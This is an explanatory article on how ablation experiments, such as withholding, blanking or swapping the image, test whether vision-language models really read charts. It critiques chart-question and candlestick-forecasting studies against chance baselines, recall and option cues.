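# Do vision-language models read charts? How ablation experiments separate the image from the text

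## What a chart-reading model receives and where a right answer can come from

A vision-language model is an AI system that takes images and text as input and answers in text. People upload a bar chart from an annual report and ask a question about it, or upload a price chart and ask where the price is heading. A right answer does not prove that the model read the chart, because the question, the words printed on the chart, a report pasted in beside it or a fact learned in training may have been enough. Researchers use the term *capability attribution* for finding out which input or ability produced a score. They do this mostly by experiment, removing or changing the chart and seeing what happens to the answers.

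### From pixels to vectors

A language model cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words), turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers), and predicts the answer one token at a time. An image therefore has to become vectors too. The textbook *From Pixels to Prompts* (Vo, 2026) divides a vision-language model into a visual encoder that turns the image into vectors, a language model, and a fusion mechanism that lets the language model use those vectors.

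Dong and Crisan (2025), in *Probing the Visualization Literacy of Vision Language Models*, go through the most common design step by step. The system resizes the image and cuts it into square patches, for example 16 pixels on a side. The encoder turns the patches into vectors, and an adapter converts those into the format that the language model expects. The system then joins them to the vectors of the question. In a slightly simplified form of the notation in *Towards Understanding Multimodal Fine-Tuning* (2026), the language model receives one sequence,

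X = [v₁, …, v_N, t₁, …, t_M],

where the v's come from the image and the t's from the text. Inside the model, self-attention layers let each position in the sequence take in information from other positions, so the word "tallest" in a question can connect with the patches that hold the tallest bar. It can, but nothing in the design forces it to. (Some models keep the image out of the sequence and feed it in through separate cross-attention layers. Dong and Crisan call that deep fusion, and the joined sequence early fusion.)

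Most developers start from an encoder trained on some other image task. *Unbundling Multimodal Vision Encoding* (Brown, Hoang and colleagues, 2026) lists some exceptions, including Kimi K3, whose developers trained the encoder from scratch along with the rest of the model, and some recent models that have no encoder. One of these is Gemma 4 12B Unified, which, according to *How Far Are We from Removing the Visual Encoder?* (2026), merges 16 × 16 pixel patches in groups of nine and passes the raw pixels of each 48 × 48 block through a few simple layers into the language model.

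How much detail survives depends on how many pixels each vector covers. Claude models use one visual token per 28 × 28 pixel patch, according to Anthropic's *Vision* guide, so a 1,000 × 1,000 image becomes 36 × 36 = 1,296 tokens. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra uses 32-pixel patches, so a 1,024 × 1,024 image becomes 1,024 patches. Gemma 3 compresses images much more. According to *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026), it splits an 896 × 896 image into 4,096 patches and averages neighbours to reduce these to 256 tokens, so each token covers 56 × 56 pixels. In a dense chart, fifty price bars spread across 1,000 pixels get about 20 pixels each, which is narrower than a single Claude patch. Very large images are also shrunk before processing, which Anthropic warns can make text less legible.

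### Questions about a chart, and forecasts from one

In chart question answering, the model receives a chart and a question in ordinary language and must answer the question. *ChartQA* (2022) gives the example of a line chart of opinions about Brazil's economy. One question asks for the peak value of the orange line. Another asks in which year opinions diverged most, which requires calculating the gap between two lines for every year and finding the largest. Masry, Do and colleagues sorted 300 of the paper's human-written questions and found that 13.0% only asked for a value, 10.7% referred to a visual feature such as colour or position, 43.0% needed several logical or arithmetic operations, and 33.3% needed both the operations and a visual reference.

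Four sets of questions come up again and again in this field:

- ChartQA, by Masry and colleagues, has 9,608 human-written and 23,111 machine-generated questions on charts from Statista, the Pew Research Center, Our World in Data and the OECD.
- CharXiv, by Wang, Xia and colleagues (2024), has 2,323 charts from scientific preprints, with questions that need no specialist knowledge beyond the chart.
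- ChartMuseum, which Tang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *ChartMuseum*, built without any help from language models in writing the questions, has 1,162 questions on 928 images from 184 websites.
- VLAT, a test of how well people read visualizations, has 53 items that cover 12 chart types and eight tasks, and researchers now give it to models as well.

Forecasting is a different job. Hu, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Do VLMs Truly "Read" Candlesticks?*, show a model a daily and a weekly price chart of the same stock and ask for its return over the next 30 trading days:

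r₃₀ = (P_{t+30} − P_t) / P_t,

where P_t is the closing price on the current day. A stock that closes at 100 today and at 108 thirty trading days later has a return of 0.08. The model has to answer with one number between −0.5 and 1.0.

The answer to a chart question can be read or worked out from the chart, but a forecast is about something the chart doesn't show, such as the price 30 days later. So a model can read every bar correctly and still forecast badly, or ignore the chart and be right by chance. Other forecasting studies also give the model tweet statistics, news sentiment or tables of company accounts. Hu and colleagues object that these mixed inputs make it impossible to credit the chart for a correct forecast.

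### How to read a candlestick chart

The price charts in these studies are mostly candlestick charts, in which each bar (a "candle") shows the open, high, low and close of one period, such as a day or a week. According to *Chart Types*, a lesson from the futures exchange operator CME Group, the candle's thick body runs between the opening and closing prices, and thin lines above and below it, called wicks, extend to the period's highest and lowest prices. The body is usually green if the price rose and red if it fell, but the colors depend on the software's settings.

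If a stock opens at 100, falls to 99, climbs to 106 and closes at 104, its candle for that day has a green body from 100 to 104, a short wick down to 99 and a longer one up to 106. Traders take a long body as a sign of strong buying or selling, and long wicks as a sign that neither buyers nor sellers were in control throughout.

A row of volume bars often appears below the candles. Each bar's height shows the amount traded in that period, and its colour matches the candle above it, as Penn State's course page *Trend Indicators* explains. The smooth lines over the candles are moving averages. A five-day moving average is the mean of the last five closing prices, so after closes of 10, 11, 12, 13 and 14 it is 12. If the next close is 20, the 10 drops out and the average rises to 14, well behind the price. A longer window gives a smoother line that lags further. The line summarises past prices,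 and Penn State's instructor tells students that it gives no information about the future.

Hu and colleagues put all of this into their images. Each chart has up to 50 candles, moving averages over 5, 20 and 90 periods, and a volume panel underneath. Each image also has a text header. One of them, "000001.SZ Weekly Kline (End: 2023-01-31)", gives the stock's code and a date. ("Kline" is another word for candlestick chart.)

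### Five routes to the same answer

Suppose a bar chart shows the yearly sales, in millions of dollars, of a listed company called Brackwell. The question is "What were Brackwell's sales in 2023?", and the options are 38, 48, 58 and 84. The right answer is 48, and a model can reach it in at least five ways.

A model can use the drawn marks, the parts of a chart that show data by their shape, position, length or colour. The 2023 bar ends just under the gridline at 50, and 48 is the only answer option near that height.

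A chart-reading model can use the words and numbers printed in the image, such as a "48" above a bar. Tang and colleagues classify copying "37%" from the label on a pie slice as textual reasoning, even though the label arrives as pixels, and estimating a bar's value by comparing it with the axis as visual reasoning. The two categories overlap somewhat, since estimating the bar's value also requires the numbers printed on the axis.

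The model also receives accompanying text, which is anything given beside the image, such as the question, the options, a news story or a table. If the prompt quotes Brackwell's annual report as saying that sales rose 20% in 2023 from 40 million dollars, the model can get the answer by multiplying.

Recall means answering from facts learned in training. A model could recall Brackwell's results because they were in the newspapers and the question names the company and the year. In forecasting, recall would mean that the model had already learned the "future" prices, and a header with a stock code and a date is enough to identify them. To check for this, Hu and colleagues tested two releases of OpenAI's GPT-4o, from May and November 2024, on prices from the months in between. If the later release had learned those prices, it should forecast them better.

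Finally, a model can guess from the answer options. A random guess is right one time in four, but these options also contain a clue. The options 38 and 58 are each ten away from 48, and 84 is 48 with its digits swapped. Someone might write these wrong options by altering a right answer of 48, so a model could choose 48 without the chart, the report or any memory of the company.

### Chance level, and why researchers change the inputs

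Chance level is the score expected from guessing. It is 25% with four equally likely options, and 50% with yes/no questions if half the answers are yes. If 70% of the answers are yes, a model that always answers "yes" scores 70%. For this reason, Wang and colleagues used equal numbers of yes and no answers in one of their tests. Tang and colleagues required every question to have at least four possible answers. Likewise, if 55 of 100 stocks rose, a model that forecasts "up" every time is right 55% of the time. A model can also beat chance without reading the chart, as the clue in the Brackwell options shows.

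A model's score therefore doesn't show how it reached its answers, and neither does a comparison of existing scores. A model that does better on charts with values written above the bars may be relying on those values, but those charts may also be simpler or have easier questions. Brown and colleagues describe the same problem in model design, where published models differ in data, architecture and computing power all at once, so comparing them cannot isolate the effect of any one choice. They instead trained all the models themselves on common data and varied one choice at a time. The same method works for inputs. An experimenter can erase the written values from a chart, leave everything else unchanged, and ask the same question again.

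An experiment like that is called an ablation. It removes or alters one input and measures how the answers change. Some ablations would change the Brackwell item as follows.

| Change to the item | Route it closes | What can still lead to 48 |
|---|---|---|
| Withhold the image | Drawn marks and printed text | Report sentence, recall, options |
| Erase the "48" above the bar | The printed value | Bar height, report sentence, recall, options |
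| Delete the report sentence | That piece of accompanying text | Chart, recall, options |
| Replace the company's name everywhere | Recall, unless the figures are recognisable | Chart, report sentence, options |
| Ask without options | Guessing from the options | Chart, report sentence, recall |

Every row leaves some way to reach 48. A model that had been reading the bar could still answer correctly from the report after the image was removed, so an unchanged answer doesn't show which route the model used before. To find out, a researcher has to make the routes lead to different answers, for instance by redrawing the bar and its label at 58 and leaving the report sentence as it was.

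### Not needing, not using and misreading the image

People often say that a model "ignores the chart", and the phrase covers three different situations.

Whether a model needs the image to answer correctly depends on the item as well as the model. If the prompt includes the report sentence, the model can get Brackwell's sales from the text alone. The no-image test checks this by giving the model the same question without the image. If the model still answers 48, it didn't need the chart, though it may still have used the chart when it had one.

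A model may not use the image even when it contains useful information. Its answer would then be the same whatever the chart showed. When a question can be answered in several ways, withholding the image can't by itself establish that the model doesn't use it. Changing the image can establish this, or at least comes much closer.

A model may also use the image badly. Its answer then depends on the chart, but the model picks the wrong bar, misjudges a height or confuses two lines. OpenAI warns that its models may struggle with graphs in which colours or line styles vary, and Anthropic warns that Claude's counts and location outputs are approximate.

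An ordinary score does not distinguish a model that ignores the chart from one that misreads it. Suppose the researcher deletes the report sentence and the options and redraws Brackwell's bar at 58, with no number written above it. One model answers 48 from memory. Another answers 40 because it read the bar for 2022. Both score zero, although the second model took its answer from the chart and the first did not.

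## Why scores on financial charts do not show that the chart was read

In April 2026, Hu and colleagues criticized forecasting studies that mix charts with other inputs, and said that few of the researchers had run ablations to separate those inputs. The point about ablations fits some of the studies they cite better than others.

### What the earlier studies compared

Xu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *FinMultiTime*, collected news, accounts, prices and half-year candlestick charts for 5,105 American and Chinese stocks. They did compare inputs. They trained six kinds of neural network to predict the next three days of prices from the previous 50, first from prices alone and then from prices plus one extra input. But none of those networks ever received a chart. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 turned each chart into a trend score from 1 to 5, and the networks got that single digit. (It isn't even clear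 which way the scale runs. The main text makes 1 "slightly up" and 2 "significantly up", the prompt swaps them, and a figure caption puts the negative end at 1.)

Adding the digit mostly made predictions worse. With 35 stocks, the most accurate network, a Transformer, had a mean absolute error (the average size of its misses, on normalised prices) of 0.0151 on Chinese stocks without the digit and 0.0242 with it. On American stocks, the error rose from 0.0048 to 0.0089. The error was higher with the digit in all six Transformer comparisons, sometimes only slightly, although Xu and colleagues write that Transformers "consistently benefited" from added inputs. Their ablation measures only the value of a one-digit summary.

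*VISTA* (Khezresmaeilzadeh, Razmara and colleagues, 2025) came closer to testing whether models read charts, because some of its models received an actual picture. The task was to predict the next five daily closing prices for each of four French companies from the last 100. A language model got the prices as text, and a vision-language model got the same text plus a line chart of them. Across five such pairs, the vision-language model's mean squared error was up to 89.83% lower.

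Each pair compares two different models, so it is hard to tell whether a difference in error comes from the chart. In one pair, a DeepSeek text model with 1.5 billion parameters is compared with a vision-language model with 3.37 billion. The closest match is Gemma 3, with 27 billion parameters on both sides, where the error fell by between 9% (BNP Paribas) and 59% (Capgemini). The chart held the same 100 numbers as the text, so any gain from the chart would have to come from the format.

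Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues also sprinkled black and white specks over the chart for one model, DePlot, and left the text alone. On the hotel company Accor, the error rose from 0.0569 with a clean chart to 0.0888 with the most specks. A model that ignored the picture would have given the same forecasts throughout, so the picture did affect the answers. I'd be careful about

 taking it further than that, though. The error doesn't climb steadily with the noise: on Air Liquide it went 0.0312, 0.0163, 0.0294 at three neighbouring noise levels. DePlot's error on Accor with a clean chart was also 0.0181 in the main comparison and 0.0569 in this one, a bigger gap than the specks ever produced. And specks might throw off a model that was getting nothing useful from the chart in the first place.

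An example from Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues shows how an image can change a model's answer without the model reading it properly. They made up ten prices: 100, 102, 101, 100, 101, 102, 101, 100, 101, 100. From the numbers alone, Gemma predicted 102 and then 101. With the chart added, it predicted 101 and then 100. They say the model recognised 101 as a ceiling that the price kept hitting and never broke, but the price reaches 102 twice.

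Hu and colleagues also cite the trading test in *Open-FinLLMs* (Xie, Li and colleagues, 2024). They say the model received financial papers and reports alongside images, and earned a 55.73% return trading Tesla shares. If so, the return does not show that the model read the images, because one profit on one stock cannot be divided among several inputs.

Zhang, Li and colleagues reported a more thorough ablation in *MMTA* (October 2026). They combined the S&P 500 candlestick charts from *FinMultiTime* with closing prices and news, trained a model to forecast the next 12 trading days, and then retrained it on every smaller combination of inputs. On this dataset and two other forecasting sets, every reduced combination raised the mean absolute error, by 19.7% to 81.4%, so removing only the chart raised it by at least 19.7%. This is decent evidence that a model trained on such charts gets something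 from them, and the candles do show opens, highs and lows that the closing prices lack. It is weak evidence about models without such training. The forecasting part of the model also can't run without the price series, so the study has no forecast from the chart alone.

### FinChart-Bench has no run without the charts

In *FinChart-Bench*, Shu, Yuan and colleagues (2025) test models on what a chart shows rather than on forecasting. The benchmark has 7,016 questions about 1,200 charts from company presentations: 2,383 true/false, 2,349 multiple-choice with four options, and 2,284 that need a number. GPT-4.1 drafted the questions and people checked each one. Claude Sonnet 4 did best of the 25 models, averaging 84.32%.

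They report no run with the images withheld, so it's unclear how much of that 84% a model could get from the questions. Blind guessing would earn about half the true/false questions, a quarter of the multiple-choice ones and almost none of the rest:

(0.5 × 2,383 + 0.25 × 2,349) / 7,016 ≈ 25%.

A model could well score above chance without seeing the chart. The charts come from public presentations, so the model may remember them from training. GPT-4.1 wrote both the right and wrong options, so their wording may hint at the answer. Shu and colleagues told GPT-4.1 to write multiple-choice questions that need no information from outside the chart, but those questions may still be answerable without it.

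Llama 3.2 got 64% of the multiple-choice questions right but 5% of the numerical ones. Perhaps it could read the charts but was bad at arithmetic, or perhaps it inferred the answers from the options. Testing it without the images would help distinguish these explanations.

### Forecasts from charts alone

Hu and colleagues' remedy was to ask models to predict the 30-day return from the daily and weekly charts alone. They used stocks from the S&P 500 and the HS300, an index of 300 large companies listed in Shanghai and Shenzhen, with a test period from January 2023 to January 2025. They prompted the models to weigh the candles, moving averages and volume, to connect the two charts, and to have "STRICTLY NO bias". For comparison, they trained XGBoost, a program that combines many small decision trees, on the same price history in numerical form.

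They then counted how often each forecast had the right direction. There are four possible outcomes: a correct "up" (TP), a correct "down" (TN), a wrong "up" (FP) and a wrong "down" (FN). Accuracy is

(TP + TN) / (TP + TN + FP + FN).

The seven vision-language models scored between 49.4% and 53.5%, and XGBoost scored 50.9%.

These figures need a baseline, and 50% is not quite the right one. Claude Haiku 4.5 had 623 correct "ups", 1,834 correct "downs", 648 wrong "ups" and 1,670 wrong "downs". The stocks therefore fell in 1,834 + 648 = 2,482 of 4,775 cases, and someone who answered "down" every time would have scored 52.0%. Haiku scored 51.5%. The same sum works for every run in the published counts:

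| Model | Stocks | Forecasts | Accuracy | Always the commoner direction | Mean information coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | HS300 | 3,272 | 53.5% | 50.2% | 0.047 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | HS300 | 4,775 | 52.4% | 52.0% | 0.030 |
| Qwen | HS300 | 2,386 | 52.3% | 56.3% | 0.041 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | HS300 | 4,775 | 51.5% | 52.0% | −0.010 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | HS300 | 4,775 | 51.2% | 52.0% | 0.026 |
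| GPT-5 mini | HS300 | 4,775 | 49.6% | 52.0% | −0.009 |
| GPT-4o | HS300 | 4,775 | 49.4% | 52.0% | −0.018 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | S&P 500 | 8,468 | 51.4% | 53.7% | 0.034 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | S&P 500 | 8,408 | 51.3% | 53.5% | 0.090 |
| XGBoost | HS300 | 5,152 | 50.9% | 52.1% | 0.030 |

Seven of the nine vision-language runs score lower than a baseline that always gives the same answer, and so does XGBoost. Sonnet scores 3.3 points higher than the baseline, but on a smaller set of forecasts. On the HS300, Gemini 2.5 Pro gets 22 more forecasts right than the baseline, out of 4,775.

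If always giving the same answer would match a model's score, the score is not evidence that the model read the chart. This is true even though nobody knew in advance that "down" would be the more common answer for Chinese stocks. One can object that the baseline is unfair for that reason, and most of the models do look slightly better when compared with a coin flip, but that comparison doesn't show that they read the charts.

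The same counts cast doubt on the "investment philosophies" that Hu and colleagues find in the models. They recommend GPT-5 mini to aggressive investors because of its high recall (it predicted 52.6% of the actual rises). But GPT-5 mini answered "up" 52.9% of the time, and a model that did so at random would be expected to catch 52.9% of the rises. Similarly, Haiku correctly called 73.9% of the falls and answered "down" 73.4% of the time. How often each model gives each answer probably also explains their finding that Haiku is best at spotting stocks that keep falling and GPT-5 mini at spotting those that keep rising.

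### The information coefficient

Accuracy ignores how large a forecast was, so Hu and colleagues also report the information coefficient (IC), which is the correlation between predicted and actual returns. For one date, with predicted return p and actual return r for each stock,

IC = Σ(p − p̄)(r − r̄) / √[Σ(p − p̄)² · Σ(r − r̄)²],

where the sums run over the stocks and the bars mark averages. It is 1 if the forecasts line up perfectly with the returns, 0 if there is no linear relation and negative if the model tends to favour the losers. A fixed answer gets no credit here, because the IC rewards only telling stocks apart. Hu and colleagues average the IC over dates, and they divide that average by its standard deviation across dates to get a ratio called the ICIR, which is high when the IC is steadily positive.

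The average ICs run from −0.018 for GPT-4o to 0.090 for Gemini 2.5 Pro on the S&P 500, with XGBoost at 0.030. Multiplying the ICIR by the square root of the number of dates gives the average IC in units of its standard error, and a value of about 2 or more is the usual threshold for judging that it differs from zero. Sonnet's ICIR of 0.236 over 11 dates gives 0.8, and XGBoost's 0.312 over 16 dates gives 1.2. Gemini 2.5 Pro's 0.794 over 17 dates on the S&P 500 gives 3.3. This is the only result in the paper that looks like real forecasting skill, though it is also the best of nine tries.

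It is somewhat unclear which return period these values cover. In their text, Hu and colleagues give Sonnet's correlation as 0.047 with five-day returns and 0.042 with the 30-day returns they had asked for. The main IC table shows 0.047, so it may be comparing five-day values for the vision-language models with an XGBoost row marked as 30-day. Hu and colleagues also take the higher five-day figure as a sign that the models pick up short-term signals, but a gap of 0.005 means very little when Sonnet's IC typically varies by about 0.2 from date to date.

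### Thousands of forecasts, sixteen dates

The 4,775 forecasts cover roughly 300 stocks on only about 16 dates, because Hu and colleagues took charts every 30 days. Stocks tend to rise and fall together, so if the market drops after one of those dates, a model that leaned towards "down" that day gets many forecasts right at once.

A standard formula from survey statistics shows how much this matters. If n forecasts come in batches of m, and the correlation within a batch between one forecast being right and another being right is ρ, they are worth about

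n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent forecasts. Hu and colleagues don't report ρ. Suppose it is 0.1. Then 4,775 forecasts in batches of 298 are worth about 156, and the standard error of an accuracy near 50% is 4 points instead of 0.7. Sonnet's 3,272 forecasts shrink to about 107, with a standard error of nearly 5 points, so its 3.3-point lead could easily be luck. A smaller ρ would make the lead more convincing.

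### Charts against tables

Hu and colleagues claim that candlestick charts "consistently outperform equivalent tabular data". Their evidence is that vision-language models given charts did better on some measures than XGBoost given numbers. But this comparison changes the model as well as the input. XGBoost was also trained on the task, while the vision-language models only received a prompt. To compare charts with tables, one would have to give both to the same model.

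The numbers don't support the claim very well either. XGBoost has a higher average IC than four of the seven vision-language models on the HS300. Its IC also varies least from date to date, with a standard deviation of about 0.10 against 0.11 to 0.26 for the other runs. Hu and colleagues credit the vision-language models with "superior predictive stability" in their discussion, but credit XGBoost with "superior stability" in their conclusion.

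They also count it in the charts' favour that the vision-language models had statistically significant ICs on more dates. Haiku had the most, on 13 of 16 dates, yet its average IC is slightly negative, so its forecasts lined up with the returns on some dates and ran against them on others. Random forecasts would rarely produce significant ICs in either direction, so Haiku was probably sorting stocks by something consistent, such as how much each had risen lately. It could have got this from the candles or from the stock code printed above them.

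### A future price is a poor test of reading

If the best possible forecast from these charts were right 53% of the time, a model that reads every candle perfectly would score 53%. A model that ignores the picture and always answers "down" scores 52% on the HS300. No realistic number of dates would be enough to tell the two models apart. Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues make a similar point about their own task, where they found that the daily changes in Accor's share price looked very similar to random noise.

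For the same reason, the low scores don't show that the models can't read candlesticks. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't test concepts such as support levels (prices at which a fall tends to stop) or trend patterns. Questions about what is in the chart, such as which day had the highest close, have definite answers, and an experimenter can edit a single candle and check whether the model's answer changes.

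### The ticker and the date

Each chart's header gives the stock code and date, so a model could rely on recall from its training data instead of reading the chart. The test window ended in January 2025, and five of the seven models came out later that year. Recall might even explain the best result in the table, since a model trained on data about Nvidia's 2023 surge could rank the stock above others in the S&P 500 without using the image.

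To check for this, Hu and colleagues compared two GPT-4o releases on the months between May and November 2024. They found similar ICs and concluded that the models had not used actual prices from after their release. But the test depends on when each model's training data ends, which can't be determined from its release date. If both versions were trained on data ending before May 2024, neither could have known those prices, and the test would give the same result however much the models relied on recall for earlier dates. The test also covers only GPT-4o, not the Claude or Gemini models.

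The paper includes no run without the charts, and none that swaps in another stock's chart under the same header. If a model's forecasts stayed the same after such a swap, they could not have depended on the candles.

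## Removing the image

Hu and colleagues left out the no-image test, which is the easiest ablation to run. But researchers can withhold an image in several ways, and the result depends quite a lot on which one they choose.

### Ways to withhold a chart

The simplest way to remove the image is to delete the Brackwell chart from the request and send everything else unchanged. The model then receives vectors for the text but none for the image, and the prompt may still refer to the missing chart. Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) ran their main tests this way in *Mirage*. For one set of college-level questions, they told the models to answer "based on the provided image(s)" but attached no images.

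Researchers can also tell the model that the image is missing. Zhong, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Charts Are Beyond Pixels*, added the sentence "No chart image is provided in this control condition." In a separate run, Asadi and colleagues told the model that the image had been removed and instructed it to "Take your best guess based on your knowledge".

Some models can't run without an image, so researchers give them a blank one. *HumanVQA* (2026) compared models and people on 960 questions that are not about charts. For the test without images, most models received only the text, but eight received a uniform grey picture. Accuracy was 49–60% without the real image and 57–94% with it. The grey picture is a reasonable compromise, but a model can still describe or react to it, so the models did not all take quite the same test.

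Finally, a researcher can attach the wrong image. In *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026) tested each of 1,000 questions with the right image, an all-black image, a different image of the same kind, and an image of another kind. The questions cover ten subject areas, of which scanned documents and infographics are the closest to charts. Qwen2.5-VL-7B answered as if the image supported the question for 74% of the black images, 38% of the wrong images of the same kind, and 24% of those of another kind. The true rates are probably lower, because human checkers confirmed only about 60% of the cases that the automatic judge flagged.

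Ahmed and colleagues attribute a model's willingness to answer questions about a black rectangle to training, in which every question comes with the right image and declining never earns a reward. When they trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B further on valid examples alone, the overall rate rose from 45% to 96%. When they added blank and wrong images, with "I can't answer" as the target, the rate fell to 6%, but the model also declined 22% of questions that came with the right image.

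### The difference and the ratio

Let A₁ be a model's accuracy with the image and A₀ its accuracy without. Researchers report either the difference or the ratio:

difference = A₁ − A₀,  ratio = A₀ / A₁.

Asadi and colleagues call the ratio the "mirage score". A ratio of 0.75 means that the model kept three quarters of its accuracy without the image.

The ratio is easy to misread because it includes luck. Suppose a model reads charts well and scores 80% on questions with four options. Without the charts it can only guess, so it scores 25%, and its ratio is 0.25 / 0.80 = 0.31. A weaker reader that scores 40% with the charts has a ratio of 0.25 / 0.40 = 0.63, although its no-image score is just as much pure luck. With yes/no questions, the good reader's ratio would also be 0.63. Subtracting the chance level c from both scores fixes this:

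(A₀ − c) / (A₁ − c).

Both readers then get zero, as they should.

*CrossPanel* (2026), a test of how models understand scientific figures, also guards against luck by presenting each question with its options in four rotated orders, both with and without the image. One of its measures is how often a model is right in all four orders. Picking a letter at random each time would achieve this on 1 question in 256. However, a model that always prefers the same wording would still be right all four times if that wording happened to be the correct answer.

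Asadi and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro on six sets of questions. Three sets are medical (radiology, microscopy and expert-level clinical cases) and three are general, including two about videos. None is specifically about charts. On average, the models kept 70 to 80% of their accuracy when the images were removed without telling them.

Luck accounts for a good part of that. All 430 radiology questions are yes/no, for example, so a guesser gets half of them right. For three of the models and three of the sets, Asadi and colleagues also give the number of questions each model got right without images, which is enough to work out the corrected ratio:

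| Set (chance level) | Model | With images | Without | Ratio | Ratio above chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MicroVQA, microscopy (20%) | GPT-5.1 | 61.5% | 43.8% | 0.71 | 0.57 |
| | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 63.5% | 44.9% | 0.71 | 0.57 |
| | Gemini 3 Pro | 68.8% | 32.1% | 0.47 | 0.25 |
| MedXpertQA-MM, clinical (20%) | GPT-5.1 | 65.5% | 43.9% | 0.67 | 0.52 |
| | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 65.9% | 49.2% | 0.75 | 0.64 |
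| | Gemini 3 Pro | 77.8% | 37.9% | 0.49 | 0.31 |
| MMMU-Pro, college subjects (25%) | GPT-5.1 | 76.0% | 47.9% | 0.63 | 0.45 |
| | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 68.0% | 49.6% | 0.73 | 0.57 |
| | Gemini 3 Pro | 81.0% | 44.6% | 0.55 | 0.35 |

The plain ratio averages 0.63 here and the corrected one 0.47. Asadi and colleagues also write that in every pairing of model and set, the accuracy without images was larger than the extra accuracy the images brought. These counts don't bear that out for Gemini 3 Pro, which gained 36.7 points from the images on MicroVQA and 39.9 on MedXpertQA-MM, more than it scored without them. (The counts may come from a separate run.)

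Still, nearly half of the accuracy above chance is a lot to keep, and part of it must come from the wording of the questions. Asadi and colleagues trained a small text-only model, with 3 billion parameters, on 100,000 questions about chest X-rays with the X-rays removed. On new questions from the same set, it beat all the large vision-language models and outscored radiologists by more than 10% on average. Without the X-rays, it must have learned which answers tend to go with which questions.

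Recall also seems to play a part. Without images, Gemini 3 Pro scored higher when the prompt named the question set. The prompts for all three medical sets named their set.

### Guessing, and declining to guess

GPT-5.1 did worse on all three sets in the table when Asadi and colleagues told it that the image was missing and asked it to guess than when they removed the image without telling it. On MMMU-Pro, it did better without being told in 23 of the 30 subjects and better when asked to guess in 5. Asadi and colleagues suggest that a model that assumes an image is present makes up a plausible one and answers from that, and so picks up cues that it misses when it is asked to guess.

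That may be right, but the evidence comes from one model and one wording of the prompt. The guessing prompt also asked the model to write out its reason, and may have made it more cautious for reasons unrelated to imaginary pictures. Asadi and colleagues say that they inferred the mechanism and haven't observed it. *Mirage Probes* (2026) looks for it in the model's internal activity.

People who build benchmarks often find and delete questions that don't need the image by telling a model the image is missing and asking it to guess. If models do better when the prompt doesn't mention the missing image, this method leaves some of those questions in, whatever the reason for the difference.

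Some newer models point out that the image is missing and don't answer, which complicates the comparison. Han, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Science Edge Evaluation*, tested 28 models on 1,116 laboratory-science questions that come with spectra, gels, microscope images and measured curves, so some of the images are charts and many aren't. They ran every question with and without its images, leaving the wording unchanged, and counted the responses that pointed out the missing image and gave no answer.

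| Model | With images | Without | Ratio | Declined because the image was missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 54.9% | 31.4% | 0.57 | 0.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.7% | 19.9% | 0.37 | 48.0% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 53.2% | 19.2% | 0.36 | 48.5% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 44.2% | 24.5% | 0.55 | 8.8% |
| Grok 4.7 | 37.0% | 12.8% | 0.35 | 51.2% |
| Intern-S1 Pro | 16.3% | 15.6% | 0.96 | 0.5% |

The ratios of GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon may differ only because Astra declines many questions and Gemini answers anyway. The ratios make Astra look far more dependent on the images, but Han and colleagues count a declined question as wrong, and Astra declined 536. It got about 222 of the other 580 right, or 38%. If it had guessed at the 536 and been right one time in four, its no-image score would have been about 32%, almost the same as Gemini's.

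(The 38% isn't a fair estimate of what Astra could do without images either. It probably answered the questions whose text gave it more to go on.)

A no-image score is a lower limit on what a model could score from the text alone. A low score may mean that the text doesn't contain the answer, or only that the model declined to answer because the image was missing. So researchers need to report how often the models declined, as Han and colleagues do, or force an answer and accept that forcing may change how the model behaves.

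Han and colleagues had also tried to remove or revise every question that the text alone could answer. Gemini 4 Argon still answered 31.4% of the remaining questions correctly without the images, so a check made when the questions are written doesn't show that later models will need the images.

### What happens on charts

Zhong and colleagues ran their control on 727 multiple-choice questions of three types, about charts they had drawn with a program. Layer attribution questions ask whether a part of the chart belongs to the reference layer (such as the axes), the data, the text, or the parts that depend on the data (such as a legend). Layer binding questions ask which parts belong together, such as which mark a legend entry stands for. Visibility ordering questions ask which of two overlapping parts is in front. The table gives accuracy in percent with the chart and then without it.

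| Model | Average of the three | Layer attribution | Layer binding | Visibility ordering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 84.0 → 64.1 | 93.0 → 84.2 | 97.5 → 71.7 | 61.5 → 36.5 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 83.2 → 59.1 | 94.0 → 88.0 | 96.2 → 42.5 | 59.4 → 46.9 |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 78.3 → 58.8 | 80.1 → 78.5 | 90.2 → 55.2 | 64.6 → 42.7 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 78.4 → 57.7 | 90.5 → 87.7 | 94.6 → 37.5 | 50.0 → 47.9 |
| InternVL3-14B | 80.5 → 61.2 | 94.3 → 90.2 | 88.9 → 37.1 | 58.3 → 56.3 |
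| InternVL3-8B | 70.5 → 60.4 | 79.7 → 87.0 | 75.6 → 26.3 | 56.3 → 67.7 |
| MiniCPM-V-4.5 | 80.4 → 54.6 | 93.4 → 92.4 | 86.3 → 26.7 | 61.5 → 44.8 |
| Random guessing | 34.8 | 25.0 | 29.4 | 50.0 |

Each model's average accuracy fell by 10 to 26 points, leaving 68% to 86% of its original average. This is close to what Asadi and colleagues found on their medical and general sets. However, the average combines three very different results.

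On layer attribution, the models still scored 78 to 92% without the chart, while guessing would score 25%. The prompt defines the four layers, so presumably a model can work out that an axis belongs to the reference layer without seeing one. A score of 93% with the chart is therefore little evidence of chart reading.

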